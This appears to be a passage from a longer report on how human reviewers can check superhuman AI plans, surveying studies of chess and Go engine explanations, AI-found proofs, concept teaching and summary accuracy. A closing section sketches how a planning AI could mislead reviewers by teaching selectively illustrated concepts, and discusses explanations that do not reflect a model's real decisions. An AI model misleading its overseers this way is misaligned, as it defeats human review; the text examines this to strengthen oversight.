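There are no reviews by authorities of superhuman grid plans to study yet, but chess players have taken advice from superhuman programs for decades. The advice is excellent and comes with almost no explanation. In 2026 several research groups tried to add explanations, and mathematicians had to do something similar for proofs that AI systems had found.

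### A score and a line of play

A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards to the best current move, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Press and Golubev (2026) report in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that Stockfish 18, the strongest engine, evaluates millions of positions per second.

The player gets a score in hundredths of a pawn, which the website Lichess converts into an estimated chance of winning:

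chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

A lead worth one pawn is a score of 100, or about 59%. The player also gets the best line, which is how the game would continue if both sides followed the engine's advice.

A chess engine's output is enough for choosing a move, but a player who wants to know why the move is good has only a number they can't check and a sequence of moves that may end before anything obvious happens. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that people can still disagree with engines but have "lost the ability to explain why".

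The best line also covers only one sequence of moves, so it doesn't help once the opponent plays something else. Cui and colleagues gave a language model the engine's answers to the opponent's three best replies at each turn, and asked it to describe the whole strategy in words. Another language model then used the description to play the puzzle against an opponent that kept choosing whichever of three replies the player handled worst. Across 100 puzzles, players did better with a description than without one, but usually worse than players who got the engine's answers as raw data. Lists of concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", mostly gave little help.

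*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) measures a similar loss, which it calls "verbalization debt". It compares two versions of a language model trained to work with a chess engine. The version that received the engine's output as text did worse than the one that received the engine's internal signals. A council member can't read those signals, so the loss may be unavoidable for human reviewers.

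### True sentences that miss the point

Language models can easily write fluent commentary on an engine's move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this commentary is true by giving models 325 chess positions, each with a move to explain to an intermediate player. An AI judge split each commentary into single claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop", and checked them with chess tools. For 125 of the positions, the researchers also counted how many of the key ideas from expert commentary the model mentioned.

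They tested four of the models both without tools and with tools that could look up attacked squares, try out sequences of moves and consult Stockfish:

| Model | Wrong sub-claims, no tools | Wrong sub-claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
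| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Tools removed more than half of GPT-5.4's errors but left its coverage unchanged. A tool can confirm that the queen attacks the bishop, but only if the model mentions the bishop. Similarly, an authority that checked every sentence of its page about the grid could remove the distortions and still miss every omission. More encouragingly, two of the other models covered far more ideas with tools, but the best result was still only 60.9%.

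A commentary on a chess move can be accurate and still omit why the move works. In one position, Black checks with the queen, forcing White's king to a particular square. Black's rook then captures a bishop with another check, opening a diagonal along which Black's queen can take White's queen. One commentary explained this sequence. Another rightly judged the first check strong and made defensible claims about it, such as that it started a direct attack on the king, but never mentioned that White loses the queen. Either commentary would have led a reader to approve the move correctly, but a reader who had to play the next move would probably have missed the win after reading the second.

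Asking an AI system whether a commentary seems good is a weak safeguard. An earlier method, which has a language model rate commentaries without checking each claim, gave 4.9 out of 5 to one in which two of the three main claims were wrong. Hebbar and colleagues also collected 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and the earlier method gave about 40% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

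The models were also bad at telling good moves from bad ones without tools. Of 265 moves, 41 were serious mistakes. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but only five of those were among the 41. With tools, it caught all 41, mainly because it could look up Stockfish's evaluations. Accepting every move would have been right 84.5% of the time because most moves weren't serious mistakes. A reviewer who approves every plan without reading it can look accurate for the same reason.

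The coverage figures are probably somewhat too low. The expert ideas for each position come from a single source, so a model got no credit for a different but sound analysis, and human checkers gave more credit than the AI judge did. The error rates are probably also too low, because human checkers often rejected claims that the judge had passed.

### A model that plays and explains

General language models play chess poorly, which limits how well they can explain strong moves. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tried to fix this with QUEEN, a four-billion-parameter model that plays and explains its moves. They connected a small language model to the neural network of Leela, a strong chess engine, so it could read Leela's internal state directly. They trained the connection on factual questions, ranging from which piece stands on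 a square to which pieces would attack it several moves later. Then they trained QUEEN on about 8,600 explanations written by a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

After that they ran a training loop seven times:

1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the three positions that those moves lead to.
3. If it recommends a mistake in any of them, the program starts again from that position, to find one where QUEEN's first look goes wrong but its look one move later is sound.
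4. Another language model merges the three later explanations into one for the starting position, giving the reasons for the best move and against the others. Its instructions forbid it to add anything new.
5. The program discards the merged explanation if Stockfish rates its line of play below QUEEN's original one. QUEEN then trains on the explanations that are left.

Each round puts what QUEEN found by looking ahead into the description of the move, so that next time it can give the description without looking ahead. This is an attractive way to write summaries because their content comes from working out consequences.

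QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071. The estimates come from only 32 games per model, but the gap is too large to be luck. Bhaskar and colleagues treat this rating as one measure of the explanations, since an explanation of a bad move is of little use. In ordinary positions, the first move of QUEEN's predicted line of play was sound 97.1% of the time, but the whole line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time.

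The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN's explanations and GPT-5.6 Sol's own both scored 3.51 for discussing the right alternatives, but QUEEN's scored only 2.76 for using chess ideas correctly, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge may favour its own style, which would make the comparison a little unfair to QUEEN. But the researchers accept that QUEEN is weak at using chess ideas correctly, and suggest that false ideas can survive the merging and pass into the next round. This is plausible because Stockfish filtered the moves in every round, but nothing filtered the ideas.

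The QUEEN study didn't have people read the explanations, so we don't know whether a player who read them would judge moves better or notice when QUEEN was wrong. QUEEN's high rating shows that it gives good advice, but players could already get better advice from Stockfish.

### Does the explanation match the decision?

A model might also choose a move for one reason and then write down another. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN would copy Leela's move and then make up an explanation for it. They picked 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, and found that QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. So QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela, though this doesn't show that its stated reasons produce its moves.

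Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether explanations matched the chosen moves on 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova deleted explicit mentions of moves from each explanation, then asked a language model to work out the chosen move from the position and the remaining text. If the explanation gave real reasons for the move, those reasons should have helped the model identify it.

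Models mostly could not recover their own moves from their explanations once the move's name was removed. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its moves 38% to 40% of the time, but two other models did so less than 10% of the time. On a smaller set of 50 puzzles, one of those two found the move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation, and 68% when the explanation still named the move, so nearly all of the explanation's connection to the move came from naming it.

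Irrelevant explanations also did some harm. When Parfenova gave a model a short explanation from a different puzzle, the correct move was among its top three choices 26% of the time, down from 42% with no explanation.

We shouldn't read too much into these results. GPT-4.1-mini is an old model, and only about half of its moves were legal. The models that tried to recover the moves were also poor players, so they might have missed a good reason. Parfenova calls the test a proxy because it can't show how a model reached its decision.

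Press and Golubev tested whether the reasons models give also apply in other chess positions. They showed a model four positions that followed an engine's best move and four that followed a weaker one, and asked for a rule that tells the two groups apart. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate those eight, but it could also be true of positions where the advantage has gone. They therefore tried each rule on 24 new positions, including eight near misses, and scored it by its worst result on any of the three types of position. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. It averaged 29.6% when it first built a collection of general chess ideas, tested them on 200,000 positions, and then chose from the collection.

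Fifteen titled players also compared explanations and preferred the ones drawn from the stock about 60% of the time. Two players shown the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts aren't very reliable judges of which explanation is better. The ideas in the stock came from the language model itself, unlike the concepts that other researchers have drawn from the engine AlphaZero and tried to teach to grandmasters.

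### Proofs that nobody has read

Players can trust an engine without understanding it because it keeps winning. Mathematicians have stronger grounds for trust because software can check every step of a proof. In Lean, the best-known example, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

The most dramatic case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician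 just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge didn't publish a readable version. He put the length of the written proof at 60,000 pages, after admitting that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The hypothesis is true, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't make the result less certain.

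A Lean check is only as reliable as the statement and assumptions it is given. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to write the proof in Lean. In one, an automated system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. In the other, a team finished by assuming the two deepest results it needed. Someone therefore still has to read what a formal proof claims and assumes, but this is far shorter than the proof.

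### Why the Jacobian counterexample works

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the best example of people making sense of a machine's result afterwards. Polynomial maps take in a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. Other kinds of maps can, such as doubling every angle on a circle, which keeps nearby points apart but sends opposite points to the same place.

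On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map in three variables that keeps nearby points apart but sends some different points to the same place. Claude Fable had helped to find it, and it fitted into a social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes. Anyone can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). To show that it keeps nearby points apart, you calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant and check that it is never zero. For this map it is −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with another proof checker in an entry dated the same day.

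This settled the question, but the formula was still strange. For a typical map of this size, more than a thousand terms would have to cancel to leave a constant. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, to explain where the formula could have come from.

He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. You can get the cubic (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) by using z − 1, z − 2 or z − 3 as the linear polynomial and the product of the other two factors as the quadratic. Three distant inputs therefore give the same output.

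Nearby pairs of factors don't give the same cubic. Suppose you know that the linear factor was close to z − 1, and the cubic you get has roots 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99. Then the linear factor's root must have been 1.01, and the other two roots belong to the quadratic. This works as long as the two factors don't share a root. You could also double the linear factor and halve the quadratic without changing the product. Tao rules out both shared roots and this kind of rescaling with a single equation.

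The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. A linear polynomial of the kind Tao uses has two coefficients, *a* and *b*, and a quadratic has three, *c*, *d* and *e*, so the inputs have five dimensions. His equation removes one dimension, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic at 1 removes another. What is left is a curved three-dimensional shape defined by two equations:

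a²e − abd + cb² = 1 and ad + bc = 1

Tao shows that polynomial formulas can turn this shape into ordinary space and back. If *a* isn't zero, you can choose *a*, *b* and *c* freely and solve for *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations reduce to cb² = 1 and bc = 1, which force *b* and *c* to equal 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. So each value of *a* gives a flat two-dimensional sheet, and he checks by calculation that the sheets fit together smoothly. He says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why they do.

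Someone who remembers school algebra can now see why distant points collide and nearby ones don't, which wasn't apparent from the original formula. Tao's construction also produces that formula, apart from simple changes of variable, so a reader can confirm that he has explained the right formula. The chess explanations had no such check. Tao's explanation holds whether or not Fable found the formula this way.

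Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen got less far in *Jacobian Conjecture*, where they could explain which terms appear in the formula but not their coefficients. The formula is also tiny compared with the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof, so we can't infer from Tao's quick success how long people will need to understand that proof, or whether it has an equally short explanation.

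### Neither a referee nor a theorem

Chess players agree on what counts as winning, and Stockfish can settle almost any dispute about a move. Hebbar and colleagues used it to check claims, and Bhaskar and colleagues used it to filter training data. A grid authority has simulators that could do part of this work, but its members disagree about how much a quieter village or a cheaper bill is worth. It also lacks expert commentary on earlier plans of the same kind, which the researchers used to find what the chess commentaries had missed.

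A chess move also has no effects off the board, so commentary never has to mention job losses, pollution or engineers losing their skills. Many of the omissions that matter most in a plan's summary therefore can't occur in chess. In one way, though, a plan is easier to summarize than a chess move is to explain, because the summary can leave out an interesting idea that wouldn't change the verdict.

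Mathematics comes closer to what a reviewer would like, since people can rely on a computer-checked proof that none of them has read. But the check shows only that a precise statement follows from the assumptions. The authority could use this method for narrow claims, such as "in our model of the grid, no single line failure cuts off a district". Engineers would read that claim and the description of the model, and a computer would check the proof. Park recommends requiring AI systems to put the claims a decision depends on into this form, but warns that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

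Proving that "the new grid will be good for the region" would require a formal definition of "good", and that definition would be as hard to review as the plan. Proofs of narrower claims would hold only for the model of the grid. For example, a proof about a model without trees would not have covered the risk of the 2003 blackout, in which power lines sagged into trees.

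## Can people be taught the concepts a summary would need?

A one-page summary can fail because its readers lack a concept, such as the unnamed pattern of shifting loads that might make the grid plan dangerous. But someone could teach the authority's engineers that pattern before they read the summary.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping circles. The overlap can be large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. For a concept outside the overlap, Hewitt and colleagues point to a move that surprised professionals when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that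 the move came from a general pattern that people still haven't identified.

People can learn new concepts, and they coin words for the ones they keep needing, such as "doomscrolling". Shared words let a summary cover more. If the load pattern takes 300 words to explain, a 500-word summary has no room to explain a second one that takes as long. If the engineers already know both patterns, the summary can name them in two words.

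### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

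AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position at a glance, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network holds a long list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, so that

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

measures how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and some lines that its search had rated worse. They looked for weights that give the chosen line a higher score at every step. (They also allowed for plans that work by avoiding something, where the chosen line should score lower.) Many sets of weights can do this, so they picked the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.

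For example, suppose a layer held the three numbers 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 2, 1 and 1 on the rejected one. Only the middle number differs, so all the weight would go to it. One of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers.

They wanted advanced concepts, so they worked with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then put each candidate concept through two tests:

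1. Could another AI system learn it? They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
2. Was it missing from human games? They tried to reconstruct the concept from the patterns that human games produce in the network, and again from the patterns that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better fit. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

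About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. Losing many of the others probably mattered little, because they were familiar ideas or applied to just one position. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that another AI system had already learned, so their results don't show how teachable AlphaZero's knowledge is as a whole.

A network's most useful concepts might be the hardest to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment* (2025) examined a chess network with 270 million parameters, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and found that the representations that win games diverge from those that match human thinking. If this holds for planners too, reviewers might struggle to learn the concepts a summary would need. But the network plays much closer to amateur level in a version of chess that shuffles the starting pieces, so some of what looks alien in it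 may be memorised detail about ordinary chess, which nobody would need to learn.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all won a world title in some form of chess. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for a concept, or a label showing which puzzles went together.

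In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero got the bishop to the same square by an apparently wasteful detour, stopping first where a black pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

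The journal version gives the number of puzzles each player solved:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The journal's table prints the fourth player's gain as six percentage points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.

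All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. With only four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four after, luck could easily move the result for one concept by a puzzle. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of how far luck might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That standard error must be wrong, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts give a value of at least 0.3. The overall gain is still probably not pure luck.

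The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange answers from AlphaZero, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think players this good look for unobvious moves anyway. They could have checked by giving other grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. They did make this comparison for the AI students, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept.

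The players scored a point only when they picked AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible measure in chess because AlphaZero is much better than any human player, though a player who found a different, equally good move would have scored nothing. It would be a poor measure for reviewers of a plan, who need to notice when the planner is wrong or pursues a goal they don't share. A reviewer trained to agree with the planner would score well but miss these problems.

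The researchers also struggled to put the concepts into words. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but say it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. So the grandmasters may have learned to use a concept nobody can define. A summary can still refer to such a concept by a label if its readers have studied the examples.

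### What Go players learned from engines

There is much more data on Go, though it doesn't come from a designed experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman engine, estimated how much worse each move left the player's winning chances than the engine's own choice would have. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

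Memorising the engines' moves doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. By the 21st move, 99% of games have reached a sequence found in no earlier recorded game, yet the players also got better at moves 21 to 50.

The players also got better at playing novel moves. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that departed from every earlier game. Before the engines arrived, this move lowered the player's winning chances by about 0.6 percentage points more than an ordinary move did. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points, even though ordinary moves had also improved by 0.6 points. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and it can't show whether playing more novel moves caused the improvement.

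The earlier *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined when Korean professional Go players started to learn from AI. For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, players could see which moves it had played but little else, and their own moves barely improved. The first open-source engines appeared in October 2017 and let players see which moves an engine was considering, its estimate of the winning chances after each, and its reply to any alternative they tried. Their opening moves soon became clearly better.

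Professionals who were away on military service, and so had little access to the engines, didn't improve. Military service before 2016 had made no such difference, so army life is unlikely to explain the result.

The paper concludes that people learn more from an AI system's reasoning than from its actions. The engines' "reasoning" here was numbers and lines of play, with no explanation in words. The two periods also differ in how much players could study. AlphaGo left roughly a hundred published games, while an open-source engine will analyse any position as often as a player likes. The players may have improved because they could practise without limit, and the military comparison can't separate this from the benefit of seeing how the engine reached its move.

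The improvement was also limited to about the first 50 moves. Professionals didn't get better at all between moves 51 and 140, where they lose the most ground to the engine. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complicated, and vary too much between games, for players to find general principles in them. If so, the grid engineers could probably learn a pattern that comes back every winter, but might struggle with one that exists only in this particular combination of 10,000 changes.

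### New words for people and models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and AI systems should coin words for the concepts they don't yet share. A useful word is neither too narrow, like one for the exact position of the chairs around one table, nor too broad, like "thing". They also think a concept has to be within the learner's reach, which is why it made sense to start with chess champions.

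One objection is that ordinary language is enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but ask us to imagine having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. That is a good reason to coin words for patterns that will appear in many plans. If a pattern matters to only one decision, describing it at length in an appendix may take less effort than teaching reviewers a new word.

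They tried the idea on Gemma, a small open model from Google, by adding one new word to its vocabulary and training only the model's internal representation of that word. In the experiment most relevant to review, they tried to capture the qualities Gemma rates highly in an answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word to stand for whatever distinguished the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusively, and when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe. A person could learn something from this about what the model rates highly. The effect was modest, with Gemma giving the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

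Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model Gemma what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple features, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a larger model turned its answers into a description. To test each description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. On average, the new words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the intended behaviour, and the descriptions moved it 83% of the way.

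Those figures are impressive, but they measure how well the descriptions work on a machine. The description of the word for wrong answers called for random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings. Such answers are wrong, so the description passed easily, but a reader probably wouldn't guess from it that the word stood for wrong answers.

Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant "in one sentence", though English speakers wouldn't understand "lack" as a request for brevity. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

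This is a problem for any authority that uses one AI system to check the wording of another's summary. Both systems might interpret a word in the same way, but differently from people, and the summary would then pass the check even though the council members misunderstood it.

Neither of the two papers taught a new word to a person, and some newer work is aimed at machine readers. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops predictive models that language models can easily interpret and uses language models as the test readers. The paper says it is unclear how well these tests reflect what people would understand.

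### Learning enough to review a plan

For the grid authority, the practical question is how long the lessons would take. Each grandmaster had a fixed amount of time to learn three or four concepts, and Schut and colleagues think the grandmasters might have learned more with more time. Suppose a grid engineer needs a day per concept and the plan depends on 40 new ones. The engineer would need eight working weeks of lessons before being able to read the summary properly. The authority could shorten this by teaching only the concepts that might change the verdict, and could reuse the lessons if next year's plan relies on the same patterns. But if each plan brings 40 new concepts, the engineers will spend much of their time learning them.

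Most reviewers are also not champions. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they expected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn new chess knowledge, and they say that other players might need a different kind of teaching. The Go results are more encouraging because they cover hundreds of professionals, not just the world's best. Still, these professionals played for a living and could check any idea against an engine within seconds, while council members have no comparable practice.

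The authority's engineers could learn the concepts and explain them to the council, much as they already explain transformers. The council would then rely on its engineers' judgment, as public bodies ordinarily do. This is better than relying on the planner, because the engineers work for the council and will still be there if the plan goes wrong.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should help people understand the models through conversation. The model would learn what the user knows and adapt its explanations, as a good tutor does. This would probably work much better than a fixed set of puzzles, but it relies more on the tutor's honesty, because a planner with a detailed picture of what each reviewer believes would be well placed to mislead them. The paper urges researchers to start while models "remain largely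 cooperative".

A planner could mislead people through the concepts it teaches them without saying anything false. Suppose it teaches engineers about a load rhythm that slows transformer wear, and calls the rhythm "healthy cycling". It shows them ten real transformers that benefited but leaves out two whose insulation cracked. The engineers would learn to recognise the rhythm and to approve of it.

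AlphaZero had no such opportunity, because the researchers extracted the concepts from inside the network without asking it for an explanation. Its objective also didn't depend on what the grandmasters learned. An authority that could extract concepts from a planner in the same way would at least choose the concepts and examples itself.

Otherwise, it could test the lessons against records of past winters that the planner didn't select. It could teach the load pattern to half of its engineers and ask all of them to predict which districts had trouble. If the pattern is real and useful, the engineers who learned it should do better than the ones who didn't. Because the predictions are checked against what happened on the grid, the planner couldn't pass the test just by getting the engineers to agree with it. If the pattern would arise only under the new plan, though, the records would contain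 no examples of it, and the engineers would have to practise on simulated winters. The simulator might leave out whatever causes the pattern.

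## How accurate are language models' summaries of long material?

Understanding every concept in a summary doesn't help an engineer if the summary omits or misstates the fact that matters. Researchers have measured how often language models make these errors when summarizing ordinary material such as hospital records, company filings, news and novels. In these tests nobody is trying to deceive the reader, and people can check the source. The grid authority would face harder conditions, though a superhuman planner would probably write better than the models tested.

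### Counting claims

Older automatic scores counted how many words a summary shared with a human-written one. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) explains that this works badly for legal summaries, partly because it misses paraphrases. Newer methods usually split a summary into small claims and score it by the share that the source supports. "The patient arrived with a fever on Tuesday and went home on Friday" contains at least three claims: the fever, the day of arrival and the day of discharge. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials with a version that takes less computation. A small model estimated how likely each sentence was to follow from the trial record, and the score was the share of sentences above 50%.

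If a summary is scored by the share of its claims that are true, one false claim in 20 gives a score of 95%, whether the error is the day of discharge or the dose of a drug. Under the stricter instructions printed in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a whole sentence fails if any claim in it lacks support. Neither method penalises omissions, so a summary that said only "The patient was in hospital" would get full marks under both.

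Scoring omissions requires deciding which facts a summary should include, and people and models don't easily agree on that. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading AI models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written grading rules, a pair of models reached 0.66.

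Human summaries can be unreliable answer keys for scoring AI summaries. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other, and more than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. Scoring an AI summary against those notes would sometimes penalize it for including facts the clinician left out.

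### What goes missing

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. It also cites *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), which found a smaller gap between the two. Of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 47% had omissions and 42% had inventions.

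To learn what a summary should include, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes would be reflected in the clinician's own summary. For a new stay, the model picks the 100 sentences it rates most likely to be reflected, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. Two clinicians then reviewed up to ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of them per summary as clinically meaningful omissions. That number would be lower if both had to agree, but it could also be too low, because the clinicians never saw anything below the top ten.

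This is a clever way to avoid arguing about importance, but it can only learn what doctors usually mention, so it would probably miss a fact that matters for one patient in a thousand.

Asking another AI system whether a summary omits anything works poorly. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact removed, added or altered, and had AI judges score both. When a fact was added or altered, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When a fact was removed, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no sentence for the judge to check against the transcript.

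The judge caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the most sensitive version caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors, so missing omissions may be a weakness of machine reviewers more than of reviewing in general.

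Models miss omissions even when they have the full original to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave models a full text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 across poems, number sequences and code changes, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Yet three of the models found *inserted* lines in poems almost perfectly. Putting a marker in each gap raised scores by about 36% on average. Newer models surely do better, but the 2026 results on medical notes suggest that the problem remains.

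A model can also seem good at finding omissions because it suggests so many additions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three older open models reviewing draft answer lists caught wrong entries 2.3 to 7.1 times as often as missing ones. The largest recovered 38% of the missing entries, far more than the other two, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to lists that were already complete.

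### Lost caveats

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three ways of widening a claim: dropping a quantity, so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients"; changing a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and the Claude models overgeneralised least. Newer models tended to be worse than older ones. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

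The study also included summaries written by experts at a medical journal's digest service, covering the same articles. Compared with these, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

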